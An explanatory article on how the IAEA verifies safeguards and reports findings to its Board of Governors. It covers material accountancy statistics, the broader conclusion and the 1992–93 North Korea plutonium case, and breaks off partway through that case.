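# How the IAEA proves its safeguards findings to the Board of Governors, and whether machine-learning outputs can count as evidence

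## What the IAEA verifies, what it may conclude and who decides

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to check that states do not use it for military purposes. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors count and measure nuclear material, install cameras and seals, take samples and study satellite images. The Director General reports the results to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report that state to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

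The IAEA collects large amounts of evidence. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the figures for 2025 that the agency gave at its safeguards symposium in November 2026: nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 seals. Machine-learning programs, which learn from examples to sort pictures or text, are an obvious candidate to help with this work. Whether their output could support an accusation against a state depends on how strong the evidence must be.

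### Why states accept inspection

Most states accept safeguards because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Inspected states also benefit. *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) describes verification as a service to them because it produces evidence that they are keeping their word.

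NPT parties without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all of a state's nuclear material under verification. These agreements are modelled on *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had such an agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, have item-specific agreements that cover only specific facilities and materials, typically because a supplier made peaceful use a condition of sale. The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have voluntary-offer agreements, which they accept to support the safeguards system.

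A state with a comprehensive agreement can add an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access, from uranium mines to nuclear waste. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had one in force. In *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2020), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, counted eight states whose breaches the Director General had reported to the Board. None had an additional protocol in force at the time.

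Some states with little or no nuclear material have a protocol that suspends much of the normal inspection regime. In mid-2025, thirteen of these states still used an outdated version, under which they need not send the agency an initial report on their material and the agency cannot carry out verification on their territory. The Director General stated in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) that the agency can no longer draw any conclusion about these thirteen states. This is due to a lack of access, not suspicion.

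### Correct declarations and complete declarations

Under a comprehensive agreement, the state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency verifies whether the declaration is correct and complete. The agency needs different evidence for each check. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the state reports it to be, in the reported amount, and complete if the state has left nothing out.

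Correctness is largely a matter of bookkeeping and measurement. The agency and the state divide facilities into accounting zones called material balance areas, and for each zone the inspectors work out a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its books should show 110 kg, but inspectors measure 109.4 kg, leaving 0.6 kg unaccounted for. Measurement error could explain that gap if the combined error could be as large as 1 kg, but the gap needs another explanation if the error could be no larger than 0.1 kg. Paragraph 30 of the model agreement therefore defines the agency's "technical conclusion" as an amount unaccounted for together with "the limits of accuracy of the amounts stated". The agency judges how much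 material matters against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which a state might make one explosive device. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

Inspectors cannot check completeness with such a calculation, because they cannot weigh material that nobody has shown them. They look for signs of undeclared material in environmental samples, satellite images, scientific publications and information from other governments. Heinonen writes that finding a clandestine facility usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA does not have. Until 1991, according to Bytchkov and Carlson, the agency lacked sufficient means to check completeness and relied on what states declared. The discovery that year of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which had used undeclared material and facilities, changed the practice. Paragraph 2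 of the model agreement already provided the legal basis, because it gives the agency a "right and obligation" to ensure safeguards on *all* nuclear material in peaceful activities. The additional protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, gave the agency better tools.

The conclusion the agency may draw about a state depends on what it was able to check. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. This "broader conclusion" rests on an evaluation of the state as a whole. For another 61, the agency reached that conclusion only for declared material. A year later, the number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75, and 63 were still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

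The IAEA can give an error margin for its conclusions about declared material, but its conclusion that nothing undeclared exists rests on a search that found nothing. The reliability of that conclusion depends on the quality of the search.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. In practice, the inspectors' report first goes through the deputy director general for safeguards, as *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* notes. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not remedy the non-compliance within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance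 and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency may also suspend the state's membership privileges.

In Heinonen's account, inspectors sort inconsistencies by size and seriousness before anything reaches the Board. A mismatch between a facility's records and what an inspector saw is a discrepancy. If it involves a significant quantity of material, the Secretariat (the agency's staff under the Director General) treats it as a possible anomaly and tells the Director General. Refused access, traces of unreported nuclear material in a sample, and a satellite image of what may be an unreported facility also count as anomalies. In every case the state first gets a chance to explain. If the explanation falls short, the agency can seek a special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77 of the model agreement. A special inspection can cover information and places beyond the routine ones,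 but the agency must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to the extra access.

Safeguards staff, lawyers and policy officials then draft the Director General's report together. The Secretariat may also give Board members a more detailed technical briefing before the Board meets. These briefings are not official statements, and the Secretariat may not put them in writing, so some of what persuades the Board may never enter the public record.

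The Secretariat reports what it measured, what inconsistencies it found and what it could not check. The Board, which is made up of governments, decides whether this amounts to non-compliance, either by resolution or through a summary by its chair. Sometimes the Secretariat uses that term itself, as it did about Iraq in July 1991, before the Board confirmed the finding. In its 2003 reports on Iran, it instead described a "failure to meet its obligations" and left the Board to decide whether this was legally non-compliance. A Board vote reflects diplomatic interests as well as evidence, so the size of the majority is a poor guide to the strength of the technical case. Both bodies have to judge how sure they must be, the Secretariat when it drafts a finding and the governors when they vote on it.

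Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but under paragraph 19 of the model agreement it "may" do so when the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place. Heinonen concludes that in practice reporting is at the Board's discretion, and his eight cases support this. The Board found Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria non-compliant and reported them for action. It reported Romania and Libya for information only. It did not report South Korea or Egypt, which contributes to a continuing dispute over what non-compliance means.

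Once the Security Council receives a report, it decides how to respond. The IAEA has neither the authority nor the means to physically stop a diversion, so reporting is its main instrument.

### What "not able to verify" asks for

Diversion means turning nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or to unknown purposes, and Bytchkov and Carlson apply the term to both declared and undeclared material. Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state without proof of diversion. It must first examine the information from the Director General and conclude that the agency is "not able to verify" the absence of diversion of material that ought to be under safeguards. This conclusion leaves open whether the government diverted anything.

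A state that wanted to build a weapon would hide the evidence and keep inspectors out, and a rule requiring proof of diversion would reward it for doing so. Paragraph 19 avoids this by making a lack of assurance a ground for action. It also protects the state in two ways. The Board must take account of "the degree of assurance provided by the safeguards measures" already applied, and must give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply the missing reassurance.

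Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on a state to take an action without delay if it decides that the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying non-diversion, even while a dispute over the agreement is under way. The Board would typically use this power to order a state to open a building to inspectors.

A recent resolution on Iran combines all these provisions. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), adopted on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, recalled the Board's June 2025 finding of non-compliance under Article XII.C, repeated that the agency was "not able to verify" the absence of diversion, and declared access "essential and urgent". The Director General's report of 4 June, which has the same title, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), explains why the agency could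 not verify this. The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025, when Israeli and American attacks halted inspections. A year later, it could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium stockpile. The Director General did not need to assert that Iran had diverted the uranium.

A drawback of the low threshold is that a state can fall below it for reasons other than concealment. Iran argued in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Director General had already rejected suspension of the agreement under any circumstances, in response to an Iranian law of July 2025 that halted cooperation with the agency. In February 2026 the agency was still asking for access. In Ukraine, too, the agency could not verify some previously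 declared material because of conditions outside Ukrainian control, and the European Union regretted that this again ruled out the broader conclusion. But Ukraine cooperated, the agency saw no sign of a proliferation concern, and it still drew its ordinary conclusion for 2025. The reason for a gap in verification and the state's conduct evidently matter as well as the gap itself, although paragraph 19 gives no rule for weighing them.

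The Board also decides when to report a state to the Security Council. It found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not report it until 9 September 2026. This was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

A state that objects has limited recourse. It can ask the Board to consider any question about how to interpret or apply its agreement, and the Board must invite it to the discussion. Most remaining disputes can go to an arbitral tribunal, but paragraph 22 excludes findings under paragraph 19. A separate clause of the Statute sends disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice.

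### Who may see the evidence

Paragraph 5 of the model agreement bars the agency from publishing what it learns through safeguards or passing it to any other state, organisation or person. The agency may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as its duties require. Paragraph 90 gives the inspected state the right to be told the results of inspections and the agency's conclusions.

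The Director General sends Board members reports on individual states marked "for official use only". The Board can lift the restriction, as it did on 10 June 2026 for that month's report on Iran, six days after the report was dated. Other reports reach the public through the press. For example, CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) relies on a confidential report that Reuters had seen. States can answer in public. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), referred the governors to an explanatory note with Iran's objections, which the agency had circulated as INFCIRC/1380.

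The IAEA Secretariat now draws up a tailored inspection plan for each state and keeps it internal. Bytchkov and Carlson report that it does not share the plan even with the state concerned, which some governments see as a lack of transparency. An outsider can therefore often read a finding without being able to check the data or planning behind it.

### Terms for weighing evidence

A speed camera illustrates the vocabulary. Suppose the camera photographs a car twice, half a second apart, and lines painted on the road show that the car moved 12.5 metres in between. That is 25 metres a second, or 90 km/h, and the driver gets a fine.

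The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before a body may state a finding. Many legal systems require proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction, while a civil claim can succeed if it is more likely true than not. The same two photographs might therefore be enough to win a civil claim but not to convict someone of a crime.

An *explanation* is an account of why a method produced a particular output, in a form that someone else can test. Here it consists of the photographs, the painted lines and a division. A driver who doubts the result can measure the lines. Paragraph 90 of the model agreement entitles a state to hear the agency's conclusions but does not oblige the agency to show its reasoning.

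*Reproducibility* is whether another party with the same data and method gets the same result. Anyone with the two photographs can redo the calculation. Safeguards inspectors may obtain duplicates of the samples a facility takes, so the agency can measure the same material itself. The Secretariat also says its revised procedure for planning inspections gives "reproducible results", although confidentiality means that only its own staff can reproduce them.

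*Validation* means measuring a method's error rates on test cases whose true answers are known. The police could drive cars past the speed camera at known speeds and count its mistakes. But the error rate alone does not give the chance that a flagged driver was speeding. Suppose 100 cars in 100,000 are speeding, and the camera misjudges 1% of the speeding cars and 1% of the rest. It will catch 99 speeders and wrongly flag 999 other drivers, so fewer than one flag in ten will be right. The same problem affects any search for something rare, as diversion presumably is.

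An *opaque model* is a machine-learning system whose path from input to output people cannot usefully follow. Suppose the camera is replaced with a program trained on a million video clips that, given a single photograph, returns "speeding, 93%". The program may be right more often than the old camera, but the driver has no lines to measure and no step in the calculation to dispute. Running it again on the same photograph may return 93% every time, but a reproducible result can still be wrong.

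The safeguards texts contain only parts of a rule on such methods. Paragraph 74 allows inspectors to use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". This seems to require validation, but the paragraph gives no acceptable error rate and does not specify who must be convinced. Paragraph 30 requires limits of accuracy, but only for material accounts. Paragraph 19 requires the Board to consider the degree of assurance without specifying how much is enough, and Article XII.C leaves the Board to "find" non-compliance without specifying how sure it must be. Because no text sets a standard of proof, the standard has to come from the cases: what evidence the Secretariat put before the Board, how confidently it worded its findings, and how well they held up when the state replied.

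## The broader conclusion: the yearly finding that all nuclear material is in peaceful use

Most of the Secretariat's findings clear a state. Every year it draws a conclusion about each state where it has the means to do so. The most favourable is the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The agency first drew this conclusion in 1999.

To draw this conclusion, the Secretariat must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The second finding depends heavily on the judgement of the people who assess the evidence.

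The Director General explained the procedure to the Board in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013). Governments wanted more detail and a year later received a much longer *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (IAEA, 2014). Both papers are marked "for official use only", although copies are now public.

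### Looking at the state as a whole

The agency used to plan its inspections facility by facility. In the late 1980s it began to write the Safeguards Criteria, rules that fixed how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. The rules were largely the same whichever country the facility was in.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency began to consider all of a state's nuclear activities and capabilities together, an approach it has called the state-level concept since 2004. Staff begin with an *acquisition path analysis*, which lists every technically plausible way for the state to obtain material for a weapon. In the IAEA's example, a country's only nuclear facility is a reactor, and one path would be to remove the spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant. The agency would therefore look for signs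 of undeclared reprocessing. It could visit sites under the additional protocol, take environmental samples at research institutes and study what it knows of the state's research. The analysis makes no assumption about whether the state wants a weapon.

Staff then adapt the plan to the country, using six factors:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn so far
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
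- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that keeps the nuclear accounts
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as unannounced inspections
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience in the country

The path analysis makes the search for hidden activities manageable by giving inspectors specific traces to look for, such as those a reprocessing plant would leave. Its weakness is that it covers only the paths that staff have thought of.

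### How the Secretariat evaluates a state

The agency starts with three kinds of information: what the state reports, what the agency learns from its own inspections and analysis, and everything else, including scientific papers, trade data, satellite images and information from other governments. According to the IAEA's 2014 supplement, the agency was then receiving around 700,000 entries in accounting reports and 2,100 declarations under additional protocols each year. It also received about 150 reports a year of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that suppliers had turned down. States' reports and the agency's activities supplied the great majority of the information.

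Specialists check each item before anyone relies on it. They match the shipments one facility reports against the receipts another reports. They compare a state's declared depleted uranium with the agency's directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines use depleted uranium as shielding. If particles in an environmental sample do not fit the declared activities, staff first check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from another sample. If a journal article describes an experiment with nuclear material, they consider whether the source is credible, the results make technical sense and the experiment matters for safeguards.

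The information then goes to a *state evaluation group*. The Department of Safeguards has one for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads the group, whose members have expertise in subjects such as the state's nuclear industry. They look for inconsistencies across all the information. For example, a satellite image may show a building missing from the state's site map, or a scientific paper may describe work with material not listed in its inventory. The agency then asks the state for clarification and may follow up with an inspection. The group also drafts the plan for safeguards in that state and the yearly schedule of activities.

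The group sets out its findings and proposed conclusion in a *state evaluation report*. Colleagues in the same division review the report, and the division's director must approve it. A departmental committee and its subcommittee examine it next, and a separate section checks its quality. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the results for all states to the Board in the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report.

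Before it draws any safeguards conclusion, the Secretariat must have carried out enough safeguards activities, addressed every anomaly, question and inconsistency, and found no indication that "in its judgement, would constitute a safeguards concern". These conditions contain no numerical threshold for the evaluation as a whole. Staff decide how much activity is enough, when an explanation settles a question and which unresolved issues are serious.

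If a state has an additional protocol but the Secretariat has not finished evaluating possible undeclared activities, the state receives a narrower conclusion that covers only declared material. The Secretariat may just need more time or information, so the narrower conclusion is not an accusation.

### What material accountancy can establish

The evidence for declared material is much easier to quantify. It centres on material unaccounted for, which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the measured closing stock.

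At a facility that handles only countable objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. At plants that process powders, liquids or gases, the result can differ from zero without a problem, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists the expected uncertainty when a plant closes its accounts as 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience.

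These small percentages can represent a lot of material. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% uncertainty means the material unaccounted for has a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even if nothing is missing, the figure will be more than 80 kg from zero in about one year out of three.

The agency therefore needs an alarm threshold. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and tests only for losses. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

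alarm threshold = 1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg

A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the figure as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

loss detected with 95% probability = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities of plutonium, at 8 kg each. If someone removed one significant quantity, the test would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. The agency would have to cut the uncertainty from 1% to about 0.03% to catch such a loss reliably with this test.

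A stricter limit on false alarms makes losses harder to detect. The glossary gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate, since each alarm starts an investigation and may cast suspicion on an innocent state. At 1%, the threshold in this example rises to about 186 kg, and the loss that inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting rises to about 318 kg.

More frequent accounting helps detect a sudden theft. Suppose the same plant closed its accounts every month, with 1% uncertainty on each month's 667 kg. At the original 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 22 kg in one month. But someone who removed 8 kg gradually over a year would take only 0.67 kg a month, too little to distinguish from measurement error. Testing twelve times a year also creates more false alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year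 is 46% at the 5% rate and 11% at the 1% rate. To look for gradual losses, the agency also adds up the results of successive periods and studies the trend.

All of this assumes that the plant's records are honest. An operator could instead remove material and leave the books unchanged, so that the sum still balances on paper. Inspectors guard against this by measuring a random sample of containers. The glossary gives a formula for the sample size:

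n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here *N* is the number of containers, *β* is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of containers the operator would have to empty. If a store has 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, the operator must empty four to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can must check 88 cans. A 50% chance requires 32 cans, and a 20% chance requires 11. The agency uses all three levels, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. The calculation assumes that the instruments can detect an empty can. If the operator took a little from every can, inspectors would need more precise measurements.

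Accountancy therefore has serious limits at large plants, and the agency supplements it with cameras, seals and other monitoring. But inspectors know these limits before they start. Another analyst can repeat the calculation with the same figures, and a state can dispute a particular scale, sample or error estimate. An alarm makes measurement error an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it does not prove diversion, because a bookkeeping mistake, an accident or a theft could also be the cause.

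### How the Secretariat infers that nothing is hidden

The agency has no comparable calculation for undeclared activities. At declared facilities, it plans its work around the probability of detecting a diversion within a set time. For undeclared material and activities, the IAEA states that it specifies the necessary level of work "in more general terms". The sampling formula can't be used there because it requires the total number of containers, and nobody has a list of all the places where a secret plant might be.

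Evaluators have to reason indirectly. A secret reprocessing plant would need equipment, trained people and a building, and would probably leave traces such as unusual purchases, construction visible from space, scientific publications or particles of nuclear material. If the agency looks for such traces and finds none, or finds only traces the state can explain, such a plant is less likely to exist.

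A search that finds no secret plant in a state makes it less likely that the state has one, but how much less likely depends on the chance that the search would have found a real plant. Imagine 1,000 states, of which 50 have a secret plant. A search that finds 90% of such plants will expose 45 states and miss 5. The agency will clear 955 states, and about one in 190 of them will have a secret plant. A search that finds only 20% will expose 10 states and miss 40, so about one in 25 of the cleared states will have one. In both cases, the agency could truthfully report that it had found no indication of undeclared activity in the states it cleared. Readers would need the detection rate to know how much reassurance this offers, and the agency does not attach one to the broader conclusion.

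The Secretariat draws the broader conclusion only for states with an additional protocol in force, because it considers its means of finding undeclared activities inadequate elsewhere. If a state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol, the Secretariat limits its conclusion to declared material, even if it has found nothing suspicious. This restriction keeps it from relying on an absence of evidence where inspectors lacked a reasonable opportunity to find any.

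A state evaluation is also much harder to repeat than a measurement. If two laboratories analyse the same plutonium, the expected error shows whether their results agree. Two groups evaluating the same files might weigh a satellite image or an unexplained purchase differently, and no error margin would show which group was right. Outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation because the files are confidential. The internal reviews provide a partial check, but they are a weaker test than having a second team reach its own conclusion from the original information, because the reviewers begin with the first group's report.

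Validation is harder still, because the agency cannot count the secret activities it has missed. The IAEA points out that its evaluations have "in a number of cases" uncovered material and activities that states should have declared. These cases are good evidence that the method can work, but they cannot be used to calculate how often it fails.

A mistaken broader conclusion could also be harder to correct, because the reduced checking that follows gives inspectors fewer chances to notice the mistake. Once a state has the broader conclusion, the agency no longer has to address every part of every acquisition path each year, and it generally does less inspection work at declared facilities. In 2014, 53 states were under this lighter system, called integrated safeguards. They held 75% of all nuclear material under safeguards but accounted for only about half of the agency's safeguards spending.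 Saving effort in states that appear to be keeping their word is reasonable, especially as the agency's workload grows faster than its budget. The agency also continues to look for undeclared activities in these states and draws a new conclusion each year.

### The results for 2025

The wording of a conclusion depends on the type of agreement as well as on what inspectors found. The IAEA's figures for 2024 cover 190 states:

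| Agreement in force | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without additional protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
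| Comprehensive agreement with the outdated protocol for states with little or no material | 15 | No conclusion |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | Material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary-offer agreement | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |

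For 2025, the broader conclusion again covered 75 states, and the evaluation continued for 63 others. The European Union's June 2026 statement to the Board also pointed to Ukraine and Iran, where inspectors could not check all the previously declared material.

Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion, although the agency found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. The Secretariat evidently does not let a favourable judgement about a state make up for measurements it could not take.

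The agency could not draw any conclusion about material Iran had previously declared at several facilities. Australia's representative told the Board, in *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), that this included the stockpile of highly enriched uranium. Iran also had older unresolved questions with the agency, but this gap concerned material that inspectors had once been able to measure. Reuters reported that inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed facilities by mid-November 2026.

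These two cases show how much the judgements in an evaluation depend on what can be counted. Accountancy is normally the agency's firmest evidence, but it requires access. Without access, the Secretariat cannot replace a missing measurement with a favourable or unfavourable estimate of the state's intentions. It can only report what it was unable to verify.

### What the Board receives and what the public can read

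The Safeguards Implementation Report gives the Board the Secretariat's findings and conclusions for all states, and describes how well the agency met its objectives and where it had difficulty. The 2025 edition included information on the safeguards department's use of artificial intelligence, for which Australia thanked the agency. Software that sorts information for evaluators could influence what they notice, even if people still write the conclusion.

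The governors do not receive the evaluation reports behind the individual conclusions. A governor who doubts the broader conclusion for a neighbouring country can question the Secretariat, but cannot examine the evidence as the state evaluation group did. The Board considers the yearly report and "takes note" of it, which is a much weaker act than a finding of non-compliance.

The public receives less of the report than the Board does. After taking note of the report, the Board authorises the agency to publish a background section, a summary and the Safeguards Statement, which contains the findings and conclusions. At the Board's June 2026 meeting, Australia asked for these documents to be released for 2025.

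The files are confidential because they contain industrial secrets and security-sensitive details, and states might share less if they expected publication. The Board and the public therefore have to trust the procedure, since they can learn which steps the Secretariat follows but not how it weighed a particular piece of evidence.

### Disagreement over the Secretariat's judgement

The state-level concept worried some governments because it gave the Secretariat more discretion. When the Board discussed the 2013 paper that September, several member states raised questions. The Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014 before the Director General issued the supplement. The assurances in the supplement indicate that governments wanted to know whether the agency was claiming new powers, whether it would treat states equally and how it would use information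 from third parties.

The old criteria set much the same inspection routine for similar facilities everywhere. Under a plan tailored to each state, two similar reactors may receive different amounts of attention, which raises the question of equal treatment. The IAEA answers that it assesses the six factors objectively, does not use them to grade states and leaves out political considerations. It later added that the list of factors is exhaustive and that the new approach creates no additional obligations for states. These limits are useful, but evaluators still have to use judgement. For example, they can establish that a state sent in its declarations late, but they have to decide how much the delay should matter.

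Information from other governments is more sensitive, because a rival may have reasons to mislead the agency. The Secretariat defends using it on the grounds that it makes up a very small part of the total, that staff examine it critically, and that any follow-up begins with the state concerned. It acknowledges that some of this information has turned out to lack credibility and some has proved accurate. The small share is only partly reassuring, because a single tip could lead inspectors to a secret plant that may not appear anywhere in hundreds of thousands of routine accounting entries.

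The Secretariat also uses procedures to control evaluators' biases. Evaluators work in groups, follow structured methods and submit their reports to several layers of review. Auditors from outside the Department of Safeguards periodically examine its processes. These measures can catch careless reasoning and help staff treat similar cases alike. They are less likely to catch a mistake that everyone in the department shares, such as overlooking an acquisition path.

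The best argument for accepting this much judgement is the agency's failure in Iraq. If the agency went back to using only countable evidence, its conclusions would be easier to check but would no longer address the possibility that worries governments most. The IAEA therefore promises "credible assurance" and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. The European Union still supported the state-level concept in June 2026, while asking for more information as the agency develops it.

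The broader conclusion also faces less opposition than an accusation would. A state that receives it has no reason to demand the underlying data or challenge the agency's reasoning, and other governments rarely have the files needed to challenge it. The Board's acceptance of the conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the same reasoning would hold up if the Secretariat accused a state and that state disputed it.

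## North Korea, 1992–1993: laboratory results shown to the Board

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its comprehensive safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. Within a year, the Board found it non-compliant. The case began with laboratory measurements of plutonium from Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang. North Korea disputed the Secretariat's evidence from the start.

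### One declared separation

Yongbyon had a small reactor, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, and an unfinished plant for reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from spent fuel. North Korea called the plant the Radiochemical Laboratory. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, recounts that officials declared they had run the plant only once, in the spring of 1990, and had extracted about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. They also said that a 1975 experiment had produced a few grams from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

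Inspectors began work in May 1992. They collected samples of the plutonium, of material caught in the equipment and of several kinds of waste. They also wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The operators were willing to provide highly radioactive waste but had no equipment for sampling it, so they improvised. North Korean officials later told the agency that some of the operators had received excessive doses of radiation.

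By July, the laboratory results no longer matched North Korea's declaration, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

### How americium dates a separation

Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, and half of it is gone after about 14.3 years. Reprocessing sends americium into the waste, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none. Americium then builds up again at a known rate. Chemists who measure both isotopes can calculate how long ago the purification took place:

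age in years = 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, and 20.6 is 14.3 divided by ln 2. A sample has about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 one year after purification, about 10 after two years, and about 16 after three. Residues from a single run in the spring of 1990 should have had about 11 per 100 by the middle of 1992. Albright reports that the agency's analyses instead suggested separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

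This method can give the wrong date. If the workers failed to remove all the americium, the plutonium looks older than it is. If a swipe picks up residues from two runs, the calculated date falls between them, so equal traces from 1989 and 1991 look like plutonium from 1990. Neither error could make plutonium from 1990 look a year younger, but North Korea could have caused that by purifying the same plutonium again in 1991, without using any new fuel. The dates alone therefore could not prove that it had reprocessed more fuel than it declared.

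### Product and waste that did not match

Comparing isotopes helped with that question. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Reprocessing leaves the proportions unchanged, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If the plutonium product and the traces in the waste come from the same fuel, they should contain the same share of plutonium-240. If that share were 2.4% in the product and 3% in the waste (invented figures), some of the plutonium in the waste must have come from other fuel.

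At Yongbyon, the share in the waste and glove boxes differed from that in the declared product, which implied that North Korea had processed additional fuel rods. The agency also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed.

In April 1993, Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch meant that there should be undeclared waste somewhere that matched the declared plutonium, and undeclared plutonium that matched the declared waste.

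### What another laboratory could repeat

The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analysed the samples together with affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States. Any suitably equipped laboratory with a duplicate sample could repeat the measurements, and anyone with the ratios could redo the dating calculation. North Korea was in the best position to check the results, since it still had the plutonium, the waste and the glove boxes. Outside scientists could examine the method but could not test the samples because of confidentiality.

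The estimate of how heavily the reactor had irradiated the fuel was harder to check. It depended on how the reactor had run and where in the core the fuel had been, so physicists who accepted the same isotope ratios could still disagree about the fuel's history.

The agency has since made swipe sampling routine. Inspectors use sealed kits of clean cotton cloths, put on fresh gloves, take several swipes at each spot and bag them separately. Seibersdorf screens the cloths and sends some to laboratories in several member states, under code numbers that hide the country of origin. More than one laboratory can analyse swipes from the same spot, and the agency keeps some swipes in reserve.

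Splitting samples exposes a laboratory's mistakes, but not contamination that happened before the split. If an inspector carries in dust from another plant, two laboratories may both measure it correctly. The agency therefore also uses blank cloths, which should contain no nuclear material, and control samples of known composition. When inspectors later found uranium particles in Iran and Syria, the particles' origin became a major point of dispute.

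### The request for a special inspection

To find out how much plutonium North Korea had separated, the agency needed to see more of the waste. By Blix's figures, separating each kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the waste is much harder to hide than the plutonium.

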